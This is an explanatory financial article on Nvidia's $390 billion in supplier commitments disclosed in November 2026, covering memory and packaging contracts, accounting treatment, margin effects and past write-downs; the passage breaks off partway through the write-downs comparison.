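# Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments, disclosed in November 2026

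## What Nvidia disclosed and who owes whom

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most large AI models, disclosed on 17 November 2026 that its supply commitments had reached $390 billion. That was the balance on 25 October 2026, the last day of its third fiscal quarter. It had grown by $111 billion, or about 40%, from $279 billion a quarter earlier. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives both balances.

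Nvidia has promised to pay its suppliers $390 billion. No customer owes Nvidia any part of that sum. Most people who follow AI want to know how much computing capacity the big cloud companies and AI labs have contracted for, and Nvidia's supply commitments are only indirect evidence of that. They are decent evidence of what Nvidia expects to sell, and Nvidia presumably knows its customers' plans better than outsiders do, but its expectations don't oblige any customer to buy.

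This was Nvidia's first report since co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, and Colette Kress presented it as interim chief executive and chief financial officer (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $390 billion, because revenue counts three months of completed sales, while supply commitments are obligations Nvidia has yet to meet, some of them lasting years. Kress told analysts that the supply agreements extend through the end of the decade, according to Kerravala. Cost of revenue, which is what Nvidia spends to make the goods it sells, is a closer comparison. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after that cost) was 74.8%, so the cost was about $29 billion in the quarter. At that pace, $390 billion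 would cover a little over three years of production, or less if sales keep growing.

### Suppliers, buyers and the calendar

Nvidia designs processors, networking equipment and complete server racks, and other companies make them. *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Nvidia's finance notes for the quarter to July 2026, lists among its risk factors the company's reliance on third parties to "manufacture, assemble, package and test our products". The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the wafers, the silicon discs that become processors. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make the memory, including high-bandwidth memory, a scarce and expensive kind that sits in stacks beside the processor. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (정, 2026), a report for the Korean news agency Yonhap, named the same three companies as the main parties to the contracts behind August's figure of $279 billion.

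The processor and memory then have to go into one package on a substrate, which is a small layered board that carries the wiring between the chips and the rest of the server. Substrates are scarce too, enough that Nvidia has announced agreements with two makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, for additional capacity. Finally, contract manufacturers assemble boards, cables and cooling into racks. Nvidia owes so much for manufacturing, despite having no chip factories, because it has to place orders at each stage well before a rack is finished.

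Nvidia's buyers include hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. According to secwatch.observer, CoreWeave, Nebius, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Oracle's cloud already have Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's $107.6 billion in data center revenue. The other $47.5 billion, or 44%, came from a mixed group that Nvidia labels AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. That share is close to the "about half" that Estrada (2026) reported in August in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*.

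AI labs, the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rent their computing capacity from cloud companies. Nvidia attributed part of the July quarter's growth in its mixed group to hyperscalers that were using AI clouds, so some capacity may pass through more than one cloud company. A single rack may therefore depend on several contracts, each with its own price and length. A lab promises rent to a cloud company, the cloud company promises to buy from Nvidia, and Nvidia promises to buy memory. The $390 billion covers only Nvidia's own commitments to its suppliers.

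Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for fiscal 2026, covers the year to 25 January 2026. Fiscal 2027 is roughly calendar 2026, and its third quarter ended on 25 October. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress had raised the growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to 75%. That fiscal year ends in January 2028 and has not yet begun.

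### One rack, from memory order to payment

A supply commitment is a promise to buy components, manufacturing work or production capacity that the supplier has not yet delivered. Readers easily confuse it with several other figures in the accounts, so this example follows one rack, with invented numbers, to show how they differ. The rack costs Nvidia $1 million to make and sells for $4 million, which gives a gross margin of 75%, near Nvidia's real one.

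In January Nvidia orders $400,000 of memory, which raises its supply commitments by that amount. No goods or money have moved, so nothing else changes. The memory maker wants cash before it sets production capacity aside, so in February Nvidia pays $100,000 in advance (a prepayment). Nvidia now has less cash, a claim on the supplier, and $300,000 left to pay under the order. In March it orders the processors, packaging and assembly for $600,000, which takes supply commitments to $900,000.

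In April, a customer signs a firm order for the rack at $4 million. That amount is added to Nvidia's backlog, the contracted sales it has yet to deliver. Nvidia's supply commitments do not change, and they would be the same if the customer had signed the previous December or if no customer had signed.

In June the supplier delivers the memory and bills Nvidia for the remaining $300,000. Supply commitments fall by that amount because the supplier has delivered. Nvidia moves the prepayment into inventory, where the memory is recorded at its full cost of $400,000. The bill goes into accounts payable, which are debts for goods already received. In August Nvidia pays that bill, and the other suppliers deliver the finished rack and send bills for $600,000. Supply commitments drop to zero and inventory reaches $1 million.

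Nvidia records the $4 million in revenue only when it delivers the rack in September. Its backlog falls by the same amount. The $1 million in inventory becomes cost of revenue, and Nvidia holds a $4 million receivable until the customer pays. By November, the customer has paid in full and Nvidia has paid its last supplier.

The table gives the balances after each step, in thousands of invented dollars.

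| Month | Event | Supply commitments | Prepayments | Inventory | Payables | Backlog | Revenue so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nvidia orders memory | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February | Nvidia pays part in advance | 300 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March | Nvidia orders everything else | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April | Customer orders the rack | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
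| June | Memory arrives | 600 | 0 | 400 | 300 | 4,000 | 0 |
| August | Suppliers finish the rack | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 4,000 | 0 |
| September | Nvidia delivers the rack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 4,000 |
| November | Nvidia and the customer pay their bills | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

In the example, supply commitments peak in March, before the customer appears anywhere in the accounts, and return to zero before Nvidia records any revenue. The actual rise of $111 billion is a net change, because deliveries reduce the total while new orders add to it. If suppliers delivered goods worth roughly the quarter's $29 billion cost of revenue, Nvidia must have made about $140 billion in new commitments. This estimate is rough because cost of revenue includes some items other than purchases and Nvidia's inventory changes from quarter to quarter.

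Nvidia's accounts also report inventory and supply commitments separately. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, the finance notes for the quarter to January 2026, lists $21.4 billion in inventory and $95.2 billion in supply-related commitments. Six months later, according to Nvidia, inventory had grown by about half, to $31.6 billion, while supply commitments had nearly tripled.

The most detailed figures on prepayments are a year old. The wiki page *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, an unsigned summary of that quarter's report, lists $50.3 billion in manufacturing, supply and capacity commitments and $3.5 billion in prepaid supply agreements. It also lists $2.77 billion that Nvidia had already recorded as a liability for obligations to buy excess inventory. This liability is an exception to the pattern in the table. Undelivered orders normally stay off the balance sheet, but once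 Nvidia expects to lose money on one, it has to record the loss even if the goods haven't arrived.

### How the headlines blur the direction

Nvidia made the $390 billion in supply commitments, but much of the coverage dropped the word "supply". The headline of Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, continues with "commitments increase to $390 billion". Because that phrase follows two sales figures, readers will naturally take it for a third and conclude that customers have ordered $390 billion of hardware. The summary under the headline mentions $540 billion of commitments "to suppliers and customers". The word "to" shows that Nvidia made these commitments, some of which support its own customers.

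Schilling's German wording in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* is even harder to interpret, because *Lieferverpflichtungen* can mean either obligations under supply contracts or obligations to deliver. If it means obligations to deliver, Nvidia would owe goods rather than money, and the $390 billion would be a backlog.

An earlier headline, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, made a different error. It concerned the July quarter, for which Nvidia reported guarantees (promises to pay if another company fails to) with a maximum exposure of $108.5 billion. The $530 billion is almost exactly the sum of those guarantees and the $366 billion and $56 billion in Nvidia's two tables of commitments, so about four fifths of it is not guarantees. The same headline put the quarter's rise in supply commitments at nearly a quarter of a trillion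 dollars. By Nvidia's figures, they rose $160 billion, from $119 billion to $279 billion.

The $390 billion is what Nvidia has committed to pay its suppliers, so it doesn't measure customer orders. The two are also priced differently, since supply commitments count parts and manufacturing at what Nvidia pays, while an order book counts finished systems at what customers pay. In the invented example, the same rack counts as $1 million in supply commitments and $4 million in an order book.

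### Which documents carry the figure

On 17 November Nvidia filed an 8-K, the form US companies use to report important events promptly. The filing included a press release on revenue, margins and earnings, and the CFO Commentary, where Nvidia explains its commitments. The Commentary is the first place to check the $390 billion figure. In the July edition, a table row labeled "Supply and capacity" spread the $279 billion over future fiscal years. The rows below it listed cloud contracts, leases, equity investments and capital spending, and all five rows added up to the $366 billion. When Nvidia uses "commitments" without a qualifier, the word therefore covers more than its commitments to suppliers.

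On the earnings call, Kress also commented on how long the agreements run. The 10-Q, the full quarterly report, is not yet available. Its notes detail inventory, payables, prepayments and purchase obligations. Nvidia normally files it on the day of its results. footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) pointed out that this time the company wrote in the CFO Commentary that the 10-Q would follow "in the coming weeks", and put a supplemental document with additional financial information on its investor website. The last time Nvidia filed the 10-Q after its results, in May 2024, the gap was a week.

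Nvidia then missed the 4 December deadline for its 10-Q. That day it filed a notice that the report would be late, citing material weaknesses in its controls, according to *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia also told investors to stop relying on its earlier assessments of those controls and on the related opinion of its auditor, PwC. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone".

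A material weakness is a flaw in a company's checks serious enough that a significant error could go undetected. It does not show that any particular number is wrong, and the published accounts of this one concern the conduct and undisclosed ties of senior executives and do not mention supplier contracts. There is no specific reason so far to doubt the $390 billion, but it remains provisional because the most recent full quarterly report on file, Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), covers the quarter to 26 July, when the figure was still $279 billion.

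## What the $390 billion buys and why it rose

Nvidia's latest full quarterly report, the 10-Q for the quarter to July, doesn't break down supply commitments by component. Nvidia (2026) wrote in it that its $279 billion in supply commitments was for data center systems, "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities", and that the purchases would serve current and future products.

Nvidia applied the word "primarily" to memory and manufacturing together, so memory alone could make up most of the total or less than half of it. 정 reported in August that the money was mainly for memory, a slightly stronger claim than Nvidia's. "Manufacturing facilities" presumably means production lines that suppliers set aside for Nvidia. Nvidia lists spending on its own equipment in a separate row for capital expenditure, which came to $8 billion.

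Nvidia's note on its commitments gives no separate figure for memory. One August headline in Tom's Hardware did, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, but $160 billion is exactly how much all supply commitments rose that quarter. The two amounts could match by coincidence, but it is much more likely that Tom's Hardware mistook the increase in all commitments for the total committed to memory. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of Nvidia's memory orders.

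Nvidia and the press have named many of the suppliers, which the table sorts by stage of production. The memory row comes from 정's report, and the other rows from Nvidia's 17 November announcement about suppliers.

| Stage | Named suppliers | What they do for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | Supply memory under long-term contracts |
| Wafers | TSMC | Makes processors with its 5nm and 3nm processes |
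| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | Join processors and memory in one package |
| Substrates | Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Make the layered boards under each package |
| Assembly | Foxconn | Builds computing and networking systems |

Nvidia didn't give dollar amounts for these rows, the number of wafers or memory stacks it has ordered, or the prices it pays. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the $390 billion is for specific parts and how much is for reserved capacity, where Nvidia pays for a share of a production line and decides later exactly what the line will make.

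Nvidia may be paying more in advance, judging by its cash flow. In the six months to July, $6.5 billion of its cash went into prepaid expenses and other assets, whereas the same line had added $0.9 billion to its cash a year earlier. Payments to suppliers are probably part of the change, although the line also includes items unrelated to supply.

### Why memory and packaging need early orders

High-bandwidth memory is slow to make and hard to replace. It consists of several memory chips stacked on top of one another, with thousands of electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. The manufacturer has to make the chips, grind them thin, bond them and test the result, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are the only large producers. They can convert lines that make ordinary memory, but to expand further they need new clean rooms and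 equipment, which take years to build and install.

A memory maker that expands for Nvidia is left with the factory if Nvidia's orders stop. The industry has gone through repeated gluts, so memory makers have good reason to ask for long contracts and cash in advance. Nvidia has reason to agree because other AI chip designers need the same memory, and Nvidia can't sell its processors without it.

Packaging can hold up production in the same way. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer that carries the wiring between them, then mounts that layer on a substrate. A shortage of any of these parts stops the finished package from shipping. Nvidia would have little reason to lock in memory for 2028 without also locking in the packaging and substrates to use it.

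The agreement with Kinsus gives an idea of how long it takes to add capacity. Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. According to Nvidia, production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity should be in place in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the announcement, even though Kinsus is expanding an existing campus. Nvidia plans a processor generation named Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and another named Feynman for 2028, as Kerravala noted, so it has to arrange supplies for Feynman before it has shipped Vera Rubin Ultra.

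Nvidia has made similar deals at other stages of the supply chain. In late October, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reported billion-dollar agreements with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical engines. Optical engines convert electrical signals into light so that data can travel between racks through glass fiber. The extra supply is due to arrive from 2027 through 2028.

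Some of these agreements may not be in the $390 billion. The quarter ended on 25 October. Uko's article appeared two days later, and Nvidia announced the Kinsus deal more than three weeks after the quarter ended. However, Nvidia could have signed the agreements before that date.

These deals are also probably too small to explain most of the quarter's $111 billion increase. If each of the six were worth $3 billion, they would total $18 billion, about a sixth of the increase. Memory and wafers are the most likely source of the rest, although this is an inference from the size of the gap and Nvidia's emphasis on memory.

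### From $50 billion to $390 billion in a year

Nvidia's supply commitments grew nearly eightfold between October 2025 and October 2026.

| Balance date | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Change on previous quarter ($ billion) | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | 50.3 | about 19 | 63 |
| 25 January 2026 | 95.2 | 44.9 | 89 |
| 26 April 2026 | 119 | 23.8 | 25 |
| 26 July 2026 | 279 | 160 | 134 |
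| 25 October 2026 | 390 | 111 | 40 |

The first balance comes from Nvidia's finance notes for that quarter, which Boardroom Alpha reproduced. The 63% increase comes from a summary of the November 2025 earnings call that the investment blog climateerinvest (2025) reposted. Together, these figures imply a balance of about $31 billion in July 2025.

Nvidia changed how it labeled these commitments during the year, so some of the balances may not be comparable. It called the October 2025 and January 2026 balances "total supply-related commitments", while the July 10-Q used "supply commitments" in the text and "supply and capacity" in the table. The last three balances should be comparable, because Nvidia itself compared $119 billion with $279 billion and then $279 billion with $390 billion. The first two probably are too, since they have the same label. The change from January to April is uncertain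 because those two balances have different labels.

A broader definition of supply commitments would explain only 7% of the rise since October 2025, even if it produced the whole $23.8 billion increase in the April quarter. If Nvidia narrowed the definition instead, commitments grew faster than the table shows.

Adding back deliveries, as in the earlier estimate of $140 billion for the October quarter, gives about $44 billion in new commitments for the April quarter and $184 billion for the July quarter. Nvidia therefore seems to have added the most between late April and late July, and somewhat less in the October quarter, when the total reached $390 billion.

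In October 2025, Nvidia's supply commitments were 3.3 times its cost of revenue for the quarter, which is what it spent on the goods it sold. The ratio rose to 5.8 in April 2026, 11.6 in July and 13.4 in October. Over the year, quarterly cost of revenue slightly less than doubled while the ratio quadrupled, so most of the growth in commitments came from Nvidia buying further ahead relative to its current production, rather than from growth in that production.

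In the July quarter, cost of revenue rose 18% and the ratio of commitments to cost of revenue doubled. Buying ahead was by far the larger factor in that quarter's $160 billion increase in commitments, which seems to reflect the signing of a batch of multi-year contracts. In the October quarter, cost of revenue rose 21% and the ratio rose 15%, so growth in Nvidia's current business explains much of the $111 billion increase.

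### When the commitments fall due

The July 10-Q spreads the $279 billion over Nvidia's fiscal years.

| Period | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | 92 | 33 |
| Fiscal 2028 | 87 | 31 |
| Fiscal 2029 | 88 | 32 |
| Fiscal 2030 | 6 | 2 |
| Fiscal 2031 | 5 | 2 |
| Fiscal 2032 and later | 1 | less than 1 |

About 96% of the total is due before the end of January 2029. If the obligations are spread evenly within each fiscal year, the average dollar is due about 14 months after the July balance sheet date.

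The commitments are almost equal in fiscal 2028 and fiscal 2029, then drop from $88 billion to $6 billion. Contracts with fixed annual minimums that run until the end of calendar 2028 would produce this pattern. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but ordinary purchase orders would tend to shrink steadily from year to year, because a company needs fewer of them for distant years.

Kress said the supply agreements extend through the end of the decade, which is consistent with the July schedule. Some contracts already ran that long, but only $12 billion of the $279 billion was scheduled for after January 2029. Her remark describes the longest agreements and doesn't mean that the $390 billion is spread evenly from now until 2030.

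The equivalent schedule for October matters more, since it would show which years received the additional $111 billion. It may be in Nvidia's CFO Commentary of 17 November or, once Nvidia files it, the 10-Q for the October quarter. The secwatch.observer summary of the November filing and Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial translation of the earnings call, give only the total. Subtracting the July amounts from $390 billion would not give the new schedule, because suppliers delivered part of the $92 billion during the October quarter.

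The $92 billion is more than Nvidia needs for its sales in that half-year. Its cost of revenue was about $29 billion in the October quarter. For the January quarter, it forecasts revenue of $130 billion and a gross margin of 71–72%, which implies a cost of about $37 billion. Costs for the two quarters total about $66 billion. Much of the remaining $26 billion probably pays for parts that Nvidia will hold in inventory and sell in fiscal 2028, and some may pay for capacity rather than goods. Nvidia may also have moved some orders to later dates, as some of its agreements allow.

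For fiscal 2028, by contrast, the $87 billion Nvidia had committed in July would cover less than half the estimated cost of the goods it sells. If Nvidia meets its January forecast, fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion, and growth of 75% would raise that to roughly $741 billion in fiscal 2028. According to Eastmoney, Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72–73% that year, which would put the cost of goods sold between $200 billion and $208 billion.

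Nvidia therefore still had to arrange well over $100 billion of supply for fiscal 2028, minus whatever it could take from inventory. Orders for growth it had already planned could account for most of the $111 billion increase, without longer contracts or a more optimistic view of demand.

These forecasts also give a better estimate of how long $390 billion would last, which is about two years rather than the earlier figure of a little over three. At Nvidia's expected rate of spending, the January quarter and fiscal 2028 would use about $240 billion. The remaining $150 billion would last about nine months into fiscal 2029 if costs stopped growing.

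### More units, higher prices and longer contracts

A company's supply commitments can rise because it orders more units each year, pays more for each unit, or signs contracts that cover more years. To see how these causes combine, suppose Nvidia starts with a two-year contract for the memory in 1,000 racks a year, at the $400,000 per rack from the earlier example.

| Contract | Racks per year | Memory cost per rack | Years | Total |
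|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | $400,000 | 2 | $800 million |
| More units | 1,250 | $400,000 | 2 | $1,000 million |
| Higher price | 1,000 | $500,000 | 2 | $1,000 million |
| Longer contract | 1,000 | $400,000 | 3 | $1,200 million |
| All three changes | 1,250 | $500,000 | 3 | $1,875 million |

A 25% increase in units raises the total as much as a 25% increase in price, but only the extra units let Nvidia build more racks. The longer contract also brings more memory, but not until the third year. Someone estimating future computing capacity would want to count these changes differently.

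The changes multiply, so together they raise the total by more than the sum of their separate effects. In this invented example, they raise it by 134%, the same percentage by which Nvidia's supply commitments rose in the July quarter. Doubling the length of the contract and ordering 17% more units would give the same result without a price increase. The total alone doesn't show which combination occurred, so other evidence is needed.

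Nvidia is clearly planning to ship more units. In August, Huang told analysts that demand would support growth "much greater than 70%" in the coming fiscal year but that supply limited the forecast to 70%, Fortune (2026) reported. "Our entire supply chain is challenged," he said. In November, Kress raised the forecast to 75% and credited additional support from suppliers, according to Eastmoney's translation. If supply was the constraint, one would expect the forecast to rise after Nvidia secured more of it.

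The higher forecast explains only a little of the $111 billion increase in supply commitments, though. Five more percentage points of growth on fiscal 2027 revenue is about $21 billion in sales, and the goods sold would cost Nvidia about $6 billion. Fiscal 2027 revenue is also running above forecast. Nvidia predicted $108 billion for the October quarter and took in almost $116 billion, and that extra $8 billion in the base year adds about $4 billion to the next year's costs. Together these revisions come to about $10 billion. If most of the increase was for additional units, Nvidia either already expected in August to need them and had not yet contracted for them, or wants them for fiscal 2029 and later, for which it has published no sales forecast.

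Huang's and Kress's statements are also not neutral evidence, because a company that has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars would want investors to believe that demand exceeds supply. The sales figures offer some independent support, since revenue rose 20% in one quarter while gross margin hardly moved. Nvidia was delivering much more hardware by value, but it doesn't publish the number of racks, and a Vera Rubin rack may not cost the same as its predecessor.

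Nvidia's own descriptions suggest that longer contracts contributed to the rise. In its notes for the January quarter, Nvidia wrote that it had secured inventory and capacity to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters". By July it was writing of "the next several years", and by November Kress was speaking of the end of the decade. The ratio of supply commitments to cost of revenue also rose, from 3.3 to 13.4.

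That ratio overstates the change in contract length, because a fast-growing company has to order more for next year than it uses this year. If Nvidia had ordered only what it needed for fiscal 2028, at an expected cost of about $204 billion, those orders would equal seven quarters of purchases at the October rate. But the July schedule also included $88 billion for fiscal 2029, at a time when Nvidia's customers were planning their 2027 data centers. Contracts that reach that far ahead are the best explanation for the jump in the July quarter. For the October quarter, the main evidence for longer contracts is Kress's remark, and the missing schedule would show whether contracts did lengthen.

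The evidence for higher prices is indirect because Nvidia doesn't publish what it pays for memory. It dates back to at least November 2025, when Kress told analysts that "input costs are on the rise" and that Nvidia was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies. A year later, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) listed memory costs among the new questions that Nvidia's results raised for investors. The closest available measure of these costs is the gross margin, which stayed in the mid-seventies through October.

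### What the falling margin says about prices

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% in the October quarter to 71–72% in the January quarter. It spent 25.2 cents on goods for every dollar of revenue, and it now expects to spend 28 to 29 cents. If selling prices and product mix stayed the same, each unit would cost Nvidia 11–15% more.

The January quarter is a week longer than usual, so the contrast between revenue and cost growth is sharper on a weekly basis. Per week, Nvidia forecasts about 4% more revenue than in the October quarter and about 18% more cost. Its revenue forecasts have been too low before, including for the October quarter, but higher sales alone wouldn't restore the margin.

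Some of the decline could come from the switch to Vera Rubin, since a new product is often more expensive to make at first, but the October results suggest that the switch doesn't explain all of it. Vera Rubin brought in almost $20 billion, or about 17% of revenue, and the gross margin fell by only 0.2 percentage points from July. If Nvidia's other products kept July's margin of 75.0%, Vera Rubin's margin was about 74%. At that level, Nvidia would stay above the 71–72% it forecasts even if it sold only Vera Rubin. The effect could be larger, because the other products' margins may have risen since July and offset a weaker margin on Vera Rubin. Still, higher component prices are the more natural explanation.

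A price increase of 11–15% across the whole $390 billion would account for $39 billion to $51 billion of it. This is only a rough estimate. The true figure could be higher, because memory is a large part of the commitments and its price may have risen much more than the average component's. It would be lower if Nvidia fixed prices in its long contracts before the increases. Either way, price alone is unlikely to explain a total that has grown nearly eightfold in a year.

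Higher part prices raise Nvidia's supply commitments as soon as it signs a contract, but they lower its gross margin only when it sells the rack containing those parts. The lower margin in the January quarter therefore reflects prices that Nvidia agreed to earlier. The contracts it signed in the October quarter may not affect its margin until well into fiscal 2028.

According to Eastmoney, Nvidia describes the January quarter as the low point for its margin and expects a recovery to 72–73% in fiscal 2028. That would require lower costs or higher prices. Shilov reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which suggests higher prices, although the published accounts don't give an amount. If costs stayed the same, raising the margin from 71.5% to 72.5% would take a price increase of just under 4%, and returning to October's 74.8% would take about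 13%.

Nvidia's margin can fall without reducing its profit on each rack. In the invented example, the rack cost $1 million to make and sold for $4 million. If its memory becomes $100,000 more expensive and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, it still earns $3 million per rack, but its margin falls from 75% to about 73%. To get back to 75%, it would have to charge $4.4 million, an increase of four times the extra cost. Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 is consistent with raising prices enough to cover its higher costs but not enough to restore its old margin.

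Nvidia probably has some room to charge more. On the call, Kress said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, an older generation, were paying up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Cloud companies that collect higher rents can afford more expensive hardware. According to Eastmoney's summary, Nvidia also said it was confident in its pricing but might adjust it in response to competition.

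The 75% growth forecast is for revenue, so price increases would complicate it too. If Nvidia charged 5% more for the same products, it would need to ship only about 67% more of them to meet the forecast.

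## How firmly the commitments bind Nvidia

Nvidia's contracts determine how much of the $390 billion it will have to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. Supply terms range from a forecast, which the buyer can change for free, to capacity that the buyer pays for before the supplier builds it.

To compare them using invented amounts, suppose that Nvidia expects to need $100 million of memory next year, the supplier spends $20 million getting ready, and Nvidia then finds that it needs none.

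| Arrangement | What Nvidia has agreed to | Cost if it needs no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Nothing binding; it shares its plans | Usually nothing |
| Cancellable order | Buy unless it cancels | $20 million for the supplier's expenses |
| Order it can reschedule | Buy, but on a date it can move | $100 million, paid later |
| Non-cancellable order | Buy on fixed dates | $100 million, in exchange for the memory |
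| Take-or-pay with an 80% minimum | Pay for at least 80%, used or not | $80 million, possibly for nothing |
| Prepaid capacity with a $30 million deposit | Pay part in advance | The deposit, plus anything else the contract requires |

The right to reschedule helps if a customer's data center is late, but not if the customer has gone bankrupt. A non-cancellable order leaves Nvidia with memory that it can store or resell, so its loss may be well below $100 million. Under take-or-pay, Nvidia may pay for memory that the supplier never makes. Such terms suit production lines, which cost almost as much to leave idle as to run. A deposit doesn't make the rest of an order more binding, but it weakens Nvidia's position in a dispute because the supplier already has the money.

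One agreement can combine several of these terms. A memory contract might contain firm orders for the next two quarters, a take-or-pay minimum for next year and only a forecast for the year after that.

### What Nvidia can cancel, defer or adjust

Nvidia wrote in its July 10-Q that it allows suppliers to procure inventory according to criteria it sets. It can cancel, reschedule or adjust these agreements "in certain instances" "prior to placing firm orders", according to the filing, though a change may cost it extra. Some of the commitments are therefore flexible, but Nvidia doesn't give their share of the total. It also doesn't describe any way to cancel or change a firm order.

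The flexible commitments may be mostly for assembly. In earlier annual reports, Nvidia used nearly the same sentence specifically about contract manufacturers, which buy parts on its behalf, and said a change would cost it whatever they had spent by the date of cancellation. It also reported that it had placed non-cancellable orders and paid premiums and deposits to secure scarce components. Memory makers and packaging companies have probably insisted on firmer terms because they have to build new production lines for Nvidia.

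Nvidia doesn't use the term take-or-pay for its supply agreements, and the evidence that they require minimum purchases or deposits is circumstantial. The nearly equal amounts due in fiscal 2028 and fiscal 2029 would fit annual minimums, and Kinsus is unlikely to more than triple the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia without a minimum or a deposit.

Nvidia was blunter in its risk factors, the section where a company lists what could go wrong. It wrote that if demand or its plans change, "we may be unable to reduce these commitments". Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely this is, but it does rule out treating the $390 billion as orders that Nvidia could simply withdraw.

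In practice, some disputes would end in negotiation. The 10-Q mentions settlements of excess purchase obligations, and a supplier that hopes to keep selling to Nvidia may agree to deliver later rather than sue. Nvidia would have less bargaining power in a general downturn, when its suppliers would be short of orders from other customers too.

### When a commitment reaches the balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, an ordinary purchase order creates neither an asset nor a debt when the buyer signs it, because the supplier hasn't delivered anything yet. Nvidia instead discloses the total in a note to its accounts. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, flagged the July increase as a material rise in off-balance-sheet obligations. On 26 July, Nvidia had $279 billion in supply commitments, about three times the $91.3 billion in liabilities on its balance sheet.

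A prepayment becomes an asset on the day Nvidia pays it, because the supplier then owes Nvidia goods or a refund. Nvidia has to write it down if the supplier fails or the reserved capacity is no longer useful. Long-term prepayments would normally appear in "other assets" on the balance sheet. Excluding listed shares, that line rose from $3.5 billion in January to $10.8 billion in July. The increase may reflect larger advance payments, which would also fit Nvidia's cash flow, but the line includes other items too.

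Nvidia must record a loss before the goods arrive if it can't cancel the order and expects the goods to bring in less than they cost. Suppose it couldn't cancel the $400,000 memory order from the earlier example. If the rack the memory was meant for became unsaleable and the memory could be sold elsewhere for only $250,000, Nvidia would record a $150,000 loss.

Nvidia immediately adds $150,000 to its cost of revenue and records an equal liability. The other $250,000 of the order stays off the balance sheet. When the memory arrives, Nvidia removes the liability, records the $400,000 it owes the supplier, and puts the memory into inventory at $250,000. If it later sells the memory for $300,000, it reports a profit of $50,000. It can't raise the value of the inventory before then, so a recovery, which companies call a release of the provision, appears in the accounts only when the company uses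 or sells the goods, or settles with the supplier for less than it had set aside.

If Nvidia could have canceled the same order for $20,000, it would have lost only $20,000. The size of a write-down therefore depends on the contract's terms as well as on demand.

Nvidia's liability for excess purchase obligations depends on the company's own forecast. The liability fell from $2.7 billion in January to $2.1 billion in July while supply commitments nearly tripled, taking it from 2.9% of commitments to 0.8%. Nvidia evidently expected to use almost everything it had ordered. But it placed the orders based on the same judgment, so the small liability isn't independent evidence that the orders are safe.

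### Write-downs in 2001, 2022 and 2025

Nvidia has misjudged its purchases before. Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment during the dot-com boom, did so on a scale investors still remember.

| Case | Charge | What failed | Recovered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2001 | $2.25 billion | Demand | Just under a third by July 2002 |
| Nvidia, 2022 | About $2 billion over two quarters | Demand, and the timing of a product change | Probably less than a third by January 2024 |
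| Nvidia's H20 chip, 2025 | $4.5 billion | Access to the Chinese market, by law | About 5% identified |

Parts were scarce in 2000, and Cisco made long-term commitments to its suppliers to get them. Late that year it was still forecasting annual growth of more than 50%. Then many of the telecom companies and start-ups that bought its equipment ran out of money. In the quarter that ended in April 2001, Cisco's sales fell 30% from the previous quarter, and it wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. It recovered about $190 million in the next quarter and $525 million in the following year by using or selling written-off parts and settling with suppliers.

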